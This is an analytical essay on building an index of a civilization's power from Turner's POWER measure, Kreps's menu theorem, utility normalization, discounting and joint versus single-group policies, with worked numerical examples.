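Some people want others to suffer, so cruel goals pass the first two tests. A civilization that can fully achieve ten equally weighted goals, one of them cruel, scores 1. If it then destroys its means of torture so that nobody can rebuild them, and keeps everything else, its score falls to 0.9. The standard of reasonableness excludes the cruel goal, so under that standard the score stays at 1. Whether to include cruel goals depends on the purpose of the measure. Someone who wants to know how dangerous a civilization could be should include them.

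People also disagree about which goals are unacceptable. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes several groups that each see a moral catastrophe in the present world. Some religious believers see it in most people following the wrong faith, opponents of abortion in the more than 70 million abortions a year, and environmentalists in the destruction of ecosystems. If any one of these groups listed the goals to exclude, the list would probably contain some that the others care deeply about.

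Manipulation causes a different problem. Suppose a civilization is permanently stuck with one outcome. Half its people want that outcome and half want a different one. If the two goals get equal weight, the civilization scores 0.5. Its rulers then condition the discontented half to want what they already have. If each goal is weighted by how many people hold it, the score rises to 1, even though the civilization can't do anything new. Forethought raises the similar possibility that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

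An analyst can block this by fixing one set of weights and applying it before and after, but must still decide whether the set should include goals people would hold only after manipulation. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mentions a case that shows how hard this is to decide. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The pressure was coercive, but a Mormon who grew up a century later acquired the same view from parents and teachers, as most people acquire most of their views. Anyone who excludes coerced goals would have to specify when a view that began under coercion stops counting as coerced.

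Counting the goals of people not yet born is difficult because a civilization's choices determine who those people will be. If each goal is weighted by the number of people who will ever hold it, a civilization can raise its score by creating a trillion people who want something easy to provide. Digital minds could make this practical. Forethought suggests that people could design them to enjoy their servitude and never complain.

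Leaving future people out would be no better, because their goals may differ greatly from ours. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. An analyst can avoid both problems by weighting each goal by how likely people are to come to hold it, judged from a fixed standpoint rather than from the policy the civilization later chooses. This treats future goals as another uncertainty, and economists have a theory of how to value options under that uncertainty.

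### Menus and future tastes

The theory goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), a discussion paper published in 1964, he set out to formalise what the proceedings volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes as "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". Economists now call a set of items from which a person will choose later a *menu*. Someone unsure of their later taste can value a menu by averaging the value of its best item under each taste they might have.

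Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 that this average should measure freedom. The economist James Foster, in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, gives the formula for the value of a menu A as

U(A) = p₁ · max u₁(a) + … + pₘ · max uₘ(a)

where pⱼ is the probability of taste j, uⱼ(a) is the value of item a under that taste, and each maximum runs over the items on the menu. If the items are permanent outcomes that a civilization can reach in one step, and the tastes are goals, this is POWER.

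In Foster's example, a film lover, Kamala, is sometimes in the mood for dancing and sometimes for fights. One film is worth 5 to her in the first mood and −5 in the second. Another is worth −3 and 3, and a third is worth 0 in both. If the moods are equally likely, each film alone has a value of 0, but the first two together are worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4 because she can choose the film that suits her mood. Adding the third film to those two changes nothing, because she would never pick it. Adding it to the first film alone gives 2.5, and adding it to the second alone gives 1.5. Two menus with the same score, or two civilizations with the same index, can therefore gain differently from the same new option, which cannot happen when the measure only counts options.

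Arrow wanted a measure that could rank any two menus, because he thought that freedom otherwise had no operational meaning. Foster had earlier proposed a more cautious ranking, which puts one menu above another only if the first does at least as well under every possible taste. Arrow's formula ranks every pair of menus, but only for people who have agreed on the values and the probabilities. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), a later comment on Amartya Sen's work, Arrow still gave mild support to the flexibility interpretation.

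### What Kreps proved

Arrow started from the formula, whereas Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started from a person's ranking of menus and asked when the formula could describe it. A village deciding which seeds to store, for example, may prefer barley and rye together to either one alone. If it were sure of its future taste, it would have no reason to, since it would plant only the better crop. The theorem applies to rankings of all the non-empty menus from a finite set of items that cover every pair and contain no cycles, and it has two conditions.

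The first is that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. The second is that an addition which is worthless to a menu remains worthless after the menu grows. If rye adds nothing to a store of barley and oats, it also adds nothing to a store of barley, oats and peas. Kreps proved that a ranking meets both conditions if and only if there is a finite list of tastes such that the menus rank in order of

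v(A) = max u₁(a) + … + max uₘ(a).

If the villagers' ranking meets the conditions, somebody can write down future tastes that would explain it, even if the villagers never thought about such tastes.

The formula rules out little, because the right tastes and weights can reproduce any ranking without ties in which every menu beats all the smaller menus inside it. If the menus are listed from worst to best, each can be assigned a taste that gives 0 to the items on that menu and 1 to all other items. In the same order, the tastes get weights of 1, 1/3, 1/9, and so on. Each menu then scores 0 only on its own taste and on those assigned to larger menus that contain it, which all come later in the list. Since each weight is greater than the sum of all the later ones, the worse of any two menus has the lower weighted sum, so the weighted sums reproduce the ranking exactly.

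An analyst who thinks a choice between two flag colours gives a civilization more power than a choice between two constitutions can find goals and weights that support that ranking, and so can an analyst who thinks the opposite. Saying that an index averages over the goals people might hold therefore commits its maker to little beyond the view that more options are never worse, because the rankings depend on which goals are listed and how they are weighted.

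Even that modest commitment is optional. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) allows for agents who sometimes prefer to limit their future options, like a drinker who keeps no whisky in the house, and some future tastes can carry negative weight. An analyst could give cruel goals a negative weight too, and the civilization in the earlier example would then score higher if it destroyed its means of torture. But the index would no longer measure ability, because it could fall when a civilization became able to do more.

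Dekel and colleagues also showed that a richer set of choices determines the list of possible tastes almost uniquely, though it doesn't determine how likely each taste is. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that representations of the kind Kreps introduced can't separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about which taste they will have. This is because, in the formula, a taste with probability 0.2 and values of 0 and 10 contributes as much to every menu as one with probability 0.4 and values of 0 and 5. Similarly, doubling all of a goal's scores doubles its attainable utility everywhere, which has the same effect on its contribution to the index as doubling its weight.

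For individuals, Ahn and Sarver can identify probabilities and the sizes of values separately by combining rankings of menus with data on what people later choose from them. If someone often picks an item that they had hardly cared to have on the menu, they probably underestimated how likely they were to want it, or they gain little from it when they do. With enough such choices, an analyst can distinguish the two explanations. A civilization that picks a permanent outcome does so only once, so an analyst has no comparable record of its choices.

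### Putting goals on one scale

Random goals were all on the same scale because the lottery gave each one the same range. Goals that people hold have no set range, only proportions between how good different futures are. Forethought defines these proportions by gambles. One future is twice as good as another, measured from extinction, if an even chance of the better future or extinction is exactly as good as the other future for certain. Such gambles fix all of a goal's scores except for the choice of zero and unit. The zero matters little here, since moving it shifts every civilization's score by the same amount. The unit acts as a weight on the goal when goals are averaged, and nothing in the goal determines it.

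*Range normalization* gives each goal's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best outcome a score of 1. *Variance normalization* rescales each goal's scores to have the same variance across a chosen set of outcomes. The two methods can weight goals very differently when few outcomes satisfy one of them. Suppose one outcome in a hundred satisfies the first goal, fifty in a hundred satisfy the second, and all other outcomes score 0. Range normalization makes success worth 1 for both goals. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so rescaling both to a variance of 1 makes success worth about 10 for the first goal and 2 for the second, or five times as much for the more demanding goal.

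Some method of normalization is necessary, because otherwise one goal can dominate the average. For example, one civilization might control 1 unit of resources and another 10^10 units, the most there is. Under one goal, the value of resources equals their amount, r. Under a second, it is ln(1 + r), so each successive doubling adds about the same value. A third goal is fully satisfied by 1 unit, which gives it a value of 1. Without normalization, the small civilization can attain values of 1, 0.69 and 1, which average 0.90. The large one can attain ten billion, 23 and 1, which average over three billion, almost entirely because of the first goal.

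With extinction at 0 and the best value at 1 for each goal, the scores are as follows.

| Goal | 1 unit | 10^10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to resources | 0.0000000001 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.03 | 1 |
| Satisfied at 1 unit | 1 | 1 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.34 | 1 |

The small civilization's index is a third of the large one's, although it has only a ten-billionth of the resources. Nearly all of its score comes from the third goal, so an analyst can move that score anywhere between 0 and 1 by changing the weights.

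If neither a goal nor the world has an upper limit, there is no best value to set to 1. A list of ever more ambitious goals can also make the average infinite. For example, if goal number n has a weight of 2^(−n) and a best value of 4^n, it contributes 2^n for a civilization that can fully achieve it. The goals with the least weight then contribute the most, and the sum has no limit.

Even where each goal has a best feasible value, fixing that value at 1 shrinks the stakes of an unbounded goal when people discover that they could achieve more. Forethought notes that around the 1920s astronomers began to find that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this scale would then have had to cut the stakes of any project of known size, as measured by an unbounded goal, to less than a billionth of what they had been. Forethought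 calls this absurd, since a goal whose value grows with scale shouldn't matter less because there is more to gain.

The same thing happens in the table if 10^19 units turn out to exist, a billion times more than before. The score of the civilization with 10^10 units falls from 1 to 0.51, because it now scores almost nothing on the first goal and 0.53 on the second. The civilization with 1 unit stays at 0.34. Neither has lost any ability, but a civilization with 1 unit that could gamble its survival on getting 10^10 would break even at a 66 percent risk of extinction before the discovery and a 33 percent risk after it.

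Variance normalization does not depend on the single best outcome, but it requires a list of outcomes over which to calculate the variance. A third method starts with outcomes that two goals value in the same way. For example, a goal that places no limit on value and one that limits only the value of good things may treat the badness of suffering identically. An analyst can use suffering to put both goals on a common scale, then extend that scale to other goals one pair at a time.

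Forethought tests the methods on a choice between two gambles. The safe one has a 90 percent chance of a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happy and free lives, a 5 percent chance of an ideal future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The risky one has a 70 percent chance of the ideal future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. Forethought divides its credence equally among three views, one of which treats the worst feasible future as ten thousand times as bad as the best is good. If extinction is set at 0 and the best future at 1, and the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the safe gamble averages about 0.53 and the risky one about −333. Under variance normalization, the safe gamble is only slightly better. Matching the views pair by pair reverses the ranking and makes the risky gamble much better.

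### Easygoing and fussy views

Forethought calls a moral view *easygoing* if, on that view, many plausible futures are nearly as good as the best feasible one, and *fussy* if few are. More exactly, a view is fussy if a future with more than half of the best feasible value is very unlikely (say, a chance below 1 percent), assuming people make no more serious effort than today to bring about the best outcome. In the table, the goal satisfied by 1 unit is easygoing and the proportional goal is fussy.

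The index, though, is about civilizations that make every effort to achieve a goal, and this changes which kinds of fussiness matter. A proportional view needs almost all available resources, and it also needs them put to some very specific use. A civilization that lacks the resources can't make up for them with skill. According to Forethought, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible on such a view, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. But the need for a specific use doesn't limit a civilization that knows what the goal requires and can build it, however rare such arrangements would be by chance.

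In Forethought's model of fragile value, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the product averages 1/32, or about 0.03, although each factor averages 0.5. A civilization that can set all five factors to 1 attains a value of 1. If it can set only four and must leave the fifth to chance, it attains 0.5 on average, and if the fifth is stuck at 0.1, it attains only 0.1. If value were the average of the factors instead, the civilization with the stuck factor would still attain 0.82. Goals that multiply factors in this way therefore make the index depend heavily on whatever a civilization is worst at.

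Some views are fussy about futures in general but easy for a capable civilization to satisfy. On one such view, good and bad things are counted separately, and each additional one matters less. One happy solar system provides half of the maximum possible value, and one miserable system subtracts the same amount. Forethought observes that a civilization spread over 10^22 stars would then miss half of the achievable value if even one part in 10^22 went wrong. But a civilization with that error rate could stop at a hundred stars and get almost all of the good with almost no misery, so its attainable utility is close to 1.

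For capable civilizations, the main difference between goals is therefore how much resources count toward each one. Nearly all such civilizations get full marks on easygoing goals, so those goals don't help distinguish them. In the table, the proportional and logarithmic goals each account for about half of the 0.66 gap.

Forethought doubts that many plausible views are easygoing, which counts against giving most of the weight to goals with a low ceiling, even though such goals match common intuitions. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over so small a change the curve is almost a straight line, so the view behaves like the proportional one. To be easygoing, a view has to apply the ceiling to humanity's own contribution, after letting good and bad cancel. Forethought finds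 such views hard to defend, partly because they imply that a single utopian solar system could turn an otherwise evenly balanced universe from worthless to nearly ideal. If an analyst accepts this argument and gives 90 percent of the weight to the proportional goal and 5 percent to each of the others, the small civilization's index falls from 0.34 to 0.05.

### Weighting goals by credence

Talk of plausible views suggests a principled source for the weights. An analyst who is unsure which goal is the right one could give each goal a weight equal to their *credence* in it, meaning the probability they assign to its being right. The index then has a direct interpretation. If goal i is right, and a civilization finds this out and pursues the goal as well as it can, the result is worth that goal's attainable utility, Vᵢ. The analyst gives this a probability of cᵢ. The expected value of a future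 that learns the right goal and acts on it is therefore

c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + … + cₘVₘ

which is the index. (The goals need to be on a common scale, as before.)

The index assumes that a civilization learns which goal is right before it chooses an outcome. Suppose there are two goals with equal credence and three permanent outcomes. The first outcome is ideal for one goal and worthless for the other, the second is the reverse, and the third scores 0.7 for both. A civilization that learns the right goal before choosing gets 1, while one that must choose without knowing does best to pick the third outcome and gets 0.7. The index is 1 whether or not the third outcome exists, so it gives no credit for an outcome that is tolerable whichever goal turns out to be right. Foster credits Sen with a similar point about menus. Kamala never picks the film worth 0 if she knows her mood, but if she has to book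 in advance, it is the only one that can't spoil her evening.

It is unclear whether a future civilization will learn the right goal. Forethought thinks that people with different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy mostly because these are means to different ends. Health helps both someone who cares only about pleasant experience and someone who cares about getting what they want. With more advanced technology, these two people could design quite different lives, and each might find the other's ideal nearly worthless.

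Much also depends on whether there is a right goal. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, superintelligent advisers might discover them. Otherwise, credence in a goal has to mean something else, perhaps the chance that one would endorse the goal after long reflection. But different people could endorse different goals after reflection. Forethought points out that even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, and it sees no reason why they would.

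The other assumption, that the civilization would act on what it learned, seems at least as doubtful. If moral facts exist, most people may find them alien. People could accept them without being motivated to act, just as many believe they should give more to charity but don't. If moral beliefs do motivate people, they may prefer not to acquire them. Greater wealth might help, since people who have everything they want for themselves have more to spare for others. But Forethought estimates that billionaires have about $16 trillion in total, which could earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion. A civilization might also make its most important decisions before it had learned much, and later generations might be unable to reverse them.

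William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. He now estimates 5 to 10 percent. A credence-weighted index for the same civilization could be close to 1, because it assumes the learning and motivation that he doubts.

A civilization can sometimes do well on several goals at once by dividing its resources among them, as people with different values might do through trade. Forethought imagines one group turning the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while another uses all the other galaxies for total utilitarian ends, so that each gets nearly everything it wants. Suppose a civilization has 10^10 units to divide among the three goals in the table, and resources devoted to one goal are useless for the others. It could give 1 unit to the easygoing goal, about 4 percent of the rest to the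 logarithmic goal and everything else to the proportional one. The scores are then 1, 0.86 and 0.96, which average 0.94. This is close to the index of 1, and nobody has to learn which goal is right. But if there are two proportional goals that need the resources for different things, no division averages more than 0.5.

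## How the world is divided into outcomes, and over what time

Every goal has to give a score to every state of the world, so an analyst needs a list of states before averaging over goals. Turner and colleagues define the states and the possible moves between them before they define any goals. The rules of a board game determine its possible states, but somebody has to draw up the list for a civilization, and POWER can depend heavily on how finely they divide the world.

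Suppose one civilization can settle permanently into any of three societies, while another can only die out. If each outcome's score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the first civilization has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 1/2. Now suppose the analyst lists a million kinds of extinction that differ in the pattern of ruins left behind. If the dying civilization can choose the pattern, its POWER rises to 0.999999. If chance determines the pattern, its POWER stays at 1/2, because a random pattern is worth 1/2 on average. A finer description therefore raises POWER only where a civilization controls the extra detail, but people control many details that hardly matter to anyone.

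### When every action leaves a trace

A critic raised this problem with Turner in an online discussion of the theorems. If a diagram shows a dead end and several open futures, one could just as well imagine that the dead end is a million states that merely look alike to us. Going there would then be best for most goals. The critic's other example was a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state of the world, no two series of actions lead to the same state, so the possible futures form a tree. If the student always has the same number of actions to choose from, the tree has the same shape from every state at a given time. With independent, identically distributed scores, all those states then have equal POWER.

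The same thing can happen on the island with three states. Suppose its people are extremely far-sighted, with γ close to 1, and each goal gives every state an independent uniform score. From the forest they can end up in any of three lasting states, from the pasture in two, and from the rock in one. Now suppose that each year for ten years they record in a diary which of two actions they took, and that afterwards neither the island nor the diary changes. On the rock, the two actions are fishing from the north shore and fishing from the south shore. Every starting state then leads to 2^10 = 1,024 possible diaries, each corresponding to a different final state.

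| Starting state | POWER without the diary | POWER with the diary |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| Pasture | 0.67 | 0.999 |
| Rock | 0.50 | 0.999 |

With the diary, islanders who have ruined their land appear to have lost nothing.

The critic argued that a description of the real world giving the location of every atom would work much like a record of actions, even if nobody kept one. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the present state determines the past, so anyone who knew it completely could work out every action that led to it, except where two actions have exactly the same effects. Turner objected that the imagined record is unusual because it continues even after the agent has been blown up, whereas a destroyed robot can no longer affect what a security camera records. The critic replied that one could instead imagine the robot sealed in a box, unable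 to influence anything outside. A civilization sealed underground forever would be in a similar position, but its members could still move the furniture, and each arrangement would count as a separate outcome if outcomes were defined by the location of every atom.

### What fixes the list

Turner accepted the calculation but denied that the list of states is arbitrary. Anyone who trains an artificial agent must choose how it observes the state of its world, such as through camera images or game screens, and which actions it can take. These choices, together with how the world responds, determine the model. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost ends up at a game-over screen. The claim that this screen is really 5 googolplex different states (a googolplex is 10^(10^100)) is about the program, and anyone can check that it is false. Turner agreed that if it were true, and designers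 could write goals that distinguished those states, optimal agents would tend to let the ghost catch them.

Another participant thought that this only moved the subjective choice to the design of the agent. A programmer could describe Pac-Man with just three states, one for the start, one for meeting the ghost and one for surviving, and survival would then offer no more options than death. Three states are too few to play the game well and a googolplex would be unmanageable, but many descriptions lie in between. Turner answered that the description doesn't have to be unique. To predict how the agents people build will behave, one can ask which designs people are likely to use, which is a question of fact.

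Nobody designed a civilization to receive the state of the world in a particular form, so it has no built-in list of states. The nearest equivalent is what its members can observe with their senses and instruments, but every new instrument changes that list. Suppose people can choose among three lasting outcomes, and then discover with a better microscope that each comes in ten versions, depending on which of ten familiar methods they use. POWER rises from 3/4 to 30/31, or about 0.97, although they have no new methods. Even if this counts as a gain in knowledge, it would make civilizations with different instruments hard to compare, because the highest POWER each could reach depends on the number of states on its list.

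Turner has since said that the theorems are informative about the goals an agent holds over the concepts it plans with, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. This doesn't determine how to divide the world into outcomes for a civilization either, because its members plan with different concepts. For example, a forestry office may plan using hectares of woodland, while a birdwatcher uses nesting sites.

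The list of outcomes also cannot be tested by observation. The index does not predict what a civilization will do, so no observation would refute an analyst who lists a million kinds of extinction. A mistaken model of an artificial agent, by contrast, leads to mistaken predictions, which observers can check against what the agent does. Critics of the list could only object that it is unsuitable for its purpose, and they would then have to say which differences between outcomes matter.

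### Restricting the goals instead

An analyst can keep a long list of states and restrict the goals instead. Turner pointed out that a set of goals for the original world carries over to the world with a complete record. Each goal then gives the same score to all states that differ only in the record. On the island, this restores the values of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50, however long the diary is.

Turner later generalized the idea to goals that depend only on chosen *features* of a state. In one small world, moving left leads to a triangle, and moving right gives a choice between a circle and a star. If a goal depends only on which shape the agent is standing on, at least two thirds of the ways to reassign the scores among the shapes favour going right. For a civilization, the features might be forest cover, life expectancy or the number of surviving languages, and splitting up states that share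 the same features would not change the result.

This remedy assumes that the analyst knows which features people care about and whether they want more or less of each. Suppose that goals depend only on forest cover. One civilization can permanently set its cover anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, while another can set it only from 80 to 100 percent. If every goal's score equals the cover, the second civilization leads 1.0 to 0.9. If half the goals score the cover negatively, so that less forest is better, the first leads 0.4 to 0.1 on average. With only positive weights, the index depends on the highest level a civilization can reach, but with both signs equally likely, it depends on the range the civilization controls. Turner found a similar dependence in a world where going left leads to negative coordinates and going right to positive ones. No exchange of the features turns one side's options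 into the other's, so the theorem does not determine which side is favoured, and going left is better under a goal with only negative weights.

Giving similar states similar scores avoids having to divide features sharply into those that matter and those that don't. But small allowances for trivial differences can add up. Suppose that scores are normally distributed, and that two versions of the world which differ only in the student's blog have a correlation of 0.9999. Choosing the best of a million blogs then raises the expected score by about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for choosing the better of two outcomes with independent scores. But the number of possible blogs doubles with each entry that records a choice between two actions. After about 2,300 entries, choosing the best blog raises the expected score as much as choosing the better of the two independent outcomes.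 To prevent this, the analyst has to limit how much the whole blog can affect the score, not just how much any two versions can differ.

Outcomes should include some history, because people care about how a state came about. They may value an ancient forest more than an identical replanted one, or want a debt repaid to the person who made the loan. Scores assigned to present states can't always express such goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that each of three types of task includes cases that no reward function of the usual kind can capture.

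Suppose the islanders want to graze the pasture for exactly ten years and then lay it bare for seabirds. Pasture in the third year and pasture in the eleventh are the same state, so overgrazing cannot be the only best action in the eleventh year without also being the only best action in the third. The analyst can express the goal by adding a count of grazing years to the state, but this replaces one pasture state with several.

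Including the past can change the results considerably. Turner compared different kinds of goals for an agent that flips pixels on a screen and loses all control if it flips the wrong one at the start. Goals about states moderately favoured keeping control, goals about everything the agent had observed strongly favoured it, and goals that could also depend on the agent's own actions didn't favour it at all. POWER changes in a similar way. A civilization that chooses one of two flags each year for ten years has a POWER of 2/3 if only the final flag counts, and 0.999 if the whole sequence counts. One that died out at the start has 1/2 in both cases. If goals could also depend on actions, and the dead civilization somehow went on choosing actions that had no effect, both would have 0.999. An analyst therefore needs to include the parts of the past that people care about, such as whether the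 debt was repaid, and leave out the rest.

### How much a temporary collapse counts

The list of states also determines which losses a civilization can reverse. A loss that it can undo with certainty in one step costs at most (c − b)(1 − γ) of POWER, the limit that Turner and colleagues prove in their Proposition 5.5 for scores between b and c. The limit holds because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and then do whatever it would have done there. For a single goal, let W(s) be the weighted average of future scores from state s under the best policy, so that POWER is the average of W over all goals. An agent that moves from s to s′ gets the score of s′ on the next step, which has a weight of 1 − γ, and then follows the best policy from s′. Therefore

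W(s) ≥ (1 − γ) · R(s′) + γ · W(s′),

and rearranging gives

W(s′) − W(s) ≤ (1 − γ) · (W(s′) − R(s′)).

The last bracket is a difference between two numbers that both lie between b and c, so it cannot exceed c − b.

The paper proves only the one-step case, but the argument extends to longer delays. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and a civilization collapses but is certain to return to its former state after n years. At worst, it scores 0 throughout the collapse. It can then follow the plan it would otherwise have begun n years earlier. The delay multiplies the value of that plan by γ^n, so W falls from W(s) to no less than γ^n · W(s), and the loss is at most 1 − γ^n. The same limit applies to the optimal value V* if it is multiplied by 1 − γ so that it also stays between 0 and 1.

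| Yearly γ | Largest loss, 10 years | Largest loss, 100 years | Largest loss, 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.634 | almost 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.99999 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

At a γ of 0.99999, even a thousand years in which every goal scores 0 lowers a civilization's score by only about 0.01. A civilization with 99 permanent outcomes to choose from would lose the same amount if it permanently lost the ability to bring about 50 of them. At a γ of 0.99, a thousand-year collapse could remove nearly the whole score.

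A far-sighted index therefore falls mainly when a civilization suffers losses it can't reverse. In the limit where γ equals 1, only the long-run share of time spent in each state counts. Turner and colleagues write that states from which an agent can reach more of these long-run patterns generally have more POWER, "no matter their transient dynamics". In that limit, a collapse that is certain to end doesn't lower the index, whether it lasts a century or a million years.

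This result holds only if recovery is certain. If there is a 1 percent chance that the collapse is permanent, the largest possible loss over a thousand years at a γ of 0.99999 doubles to about 0.02. The civilization must also regain the ability to do everything it could do before. If it rebuilds its cities and laboratories but cannot bring back the species that died out during the collapse, part of the loss is permanent.

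Whether a collapse counts as reversible depends on which details the analyst includes when describing the world. If every state contains a complete record of the past, no civilization ever returns to a previous state, so the limits on losses never apply. If the analyst lists only coarse features, a rebuilt city may count as the same city, because the description leaves out the remaining traces of its destruction.

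### Whose patience

Empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, which POWER avoids only if the agent has its own discount rate. A civilization has no agreed discount rate, so the analyst has to choose one, and this in effect sets a horizon. At a yearly discount factor (γ) of 0.99, half of the total weight falls on the next 69 years, which is within the lifetime of many people now alive. At 0.99999, half falls on the next 69,000 years or so.

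The choice of γ can reverse a ranking. Suppose one civilization can have any of nine permanent outcomes from next year on, which gives it a POWER of 0.9 if scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Another can have any of 99, but only after 50 years of preparation, during which its scores average 0.5. The second civilization has a POWER of 0.80 if γ is 0.99 and 0.97 if γ is 0.999. The two tie when γ is about 0.996.

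The analyst could derive γ from the risk of extinction, counting later years for less because they may never come. A γ of 0.99999 would then mean a risk of 1 in 100,000 each year. But if extinction is already on the list of states, this counts the same risk twice. It would also give a safer civilization a higher γ than one at greater risk, so their scores would differ partly because the analyst had measured them over different periods. To compare what two civilizations can do, it is simpler to use the same γ for both and include their risks in the description of the world.

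A high γ gives weight to people in the distant future, but it also makes the suffering of any one generation count for very little. A thousand-year collapse could put almost all goals out of reach for about 40 generations, yet with a high γ the index would fall by no more than 0.01. Lowering the scores for those years can't correct this, because the calculation already sets them to 0. A lower γ would give the collapse more weight if it began today, but almost none if it began in a thousand years.

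An analyst can count the loss from the collapse by including goals that treat it as permanent. Recovery doesn't bring back the people who died, and someone might consider every later state worse because of how they lived and died. Suppose that goals with a fifth of the total weight give any future after the collapse at most half the score it could otherwise have had. If the civilization could fully achieve all its goals before the collapse, those goals alone lower the index by about 0.1, ten times the largest loss from the thousand years. To include such goals, the analyst must define states that record that the collapse happened, even after people have rebuilt everything else.

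## Treating humanity as a single agent

The limit on the loss a collapse can cause assumes that a recovered civilization then follows whichever policy serves the goal best. A lone agent could carry out such a policy by itself, but a civilization would need a *joint policy*, one plan that covers the actions of all its members, which no single person can carry out.

The formula takes the maximum inside the average, which means finding the best joint policy separately for each goal, on the assumption that every member pursues that goal. The island's birdwatchers therefore help clear the forest when the goal is wool, and its shepherds leave the trees alone when the goal is birds. The calculation also assumes that nobody has to be persuaded, paid or policed, and that nobody makes mistakes.

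A joint policy also lets each member act on what any other member has seen. Suppose a storm hits the island one day in ten. A day's fishing scores 1 in fair weather and 0 in a storm, and a day ashore scores 0.4. Lookouts on the hill can see a storm coming, but the crews in the harbour can't. The best joint policy keeps the boats in on stormy days and scores 0.94 on average. If the lookouts can't warn the crews, the crews' best option is to sail every day, which scores 0.90. The formula gives the islanders 0.94 in both cases, because a joint policy sets each member's action according to the state of the world, whether or not that member knows the state.

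"Attainable" can therefore mean at least three things when the agent is a civilization. The *joint score* counts anything that some joint policy could bring about. The *institutional score* counts what existing governments, markets and other institutions could carry out if they took up the goal. The *single-group score* counts what one group could achieve, given how everyone else behaves.

### Two groups and four outcomes

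Suppose two groups each choose A or B once, which gives four possible combinations. Under each goal, every combination has an independent score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the groups act as one agent, they can pick the best of the four combinations for each goal, so their joint score, averaged over goals, is 4/5.

If only one group pursues the goal and its partner always plays A, the group can reach two outcomes and scores 2/3. If the partner tosses a coin instead, each of the group's choices is worth the average of two scores. Averages differ from each other less than single scores do, so the group gains less by choosing between them and scores 37/60, or about 0.62. A partner secretly pursuing an unrelated goal has the same effect as the coin if it is equally likely to play A or B.

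For the institutional score, suppose a council tells both groups what to do. The first group always obeys, and the second obeys nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite. The council aims at the best combination, which scores 0.80 on average. The other three combinations average 0.40, so the institutional score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76.

| Who pursues the goal | Score |
|---|---|
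| Both groups as one agent | 0.80 |
| Both groups, through the council | 0.76 |
| One group, partner always plays A | 0.67 |
| One group, partner tosses a coin | 0.62 |
| One group, partner sees its choice and sabotages it | 0.47 |

With the saboteur in the last row, the group gets the better of two worst cases. This is less than the 0.5 it gets at a dead end, so having a choice can be worse than having none when an enemy moves last.

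The gap widens as the number of groups grows. Ten groups with two choices each have 1,024 combinations, and if each combination gets an independent score, the joint score is 0.999. One group whose nine partners choose by coin toss scores about 0.507, barely better than a dead end. A civilization can therefore score near the top of the scale even when each member, acting alone, has almost no control over the outcome.

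Coordination can also change empowerment, the measure based on how much information an agent's actions can carry, though not in the same worlds. In the world with four distinct outcomes, the two groups' actions can carry 2 bits of information about the outcome whether or not the groups coordinate. Suppose instead that there are only two outcomes, one when both groups choose A and the other when both choose B, and that a mismatch leads to either at random. Groups that coordinate can then convey 1 bit, while groups that choose independently can convey at most half a bit. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv compared the two cases in many small worlds with two actions per agent and four outcomes. Coordination never reduced the information the actions could carry and at most doubled it, though they found this upper limit numerically and did not prove it.

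### POWER with several players

In a research project that Turner supervised, Jacob Stavrianos worked out the single-group score for the general case. His example is a team project in which each member has a goal for the finished product. How well a member can achieve that goal depends on whether the others follow that member's every order, sabotage everything, or, as is usual, pursue their own goals.

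The setting is a *Bayesian game*. Each player receives a goal drawn from a distribution that everyone knows, all choose their actions at the same time, and each player's reward depends on their own goal and on everybody's actions. A strategy says what a player does for each goal they might receive, possibly with some randomness. Write σ for the strategies of all the players and σ₋ᵢ for those of everyone except player i. Stavrianos then defines

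POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

where t is the player's goal, a is an action, and f is the reward that the player can expect from that action, given how the others play. The maximum runs over the player's own actions and the average over the goals they might have. With one player, this is the original idea of the best attainable reward averaged over goals.

His theorem concerns *constant-sum games*, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. The individual POWERs in such a game add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, where no player could expect to do better by changing only their own strategy.

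A player's POWER is the reward they could expect if they took the best action for each goal, so it can't be less than the reward they expect from the strategy they actually follow. These expected rewards add up to c, so the POWERs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only if nobody's POWER exceeds their expected reward, meaning everyone is already making the best response to the others.

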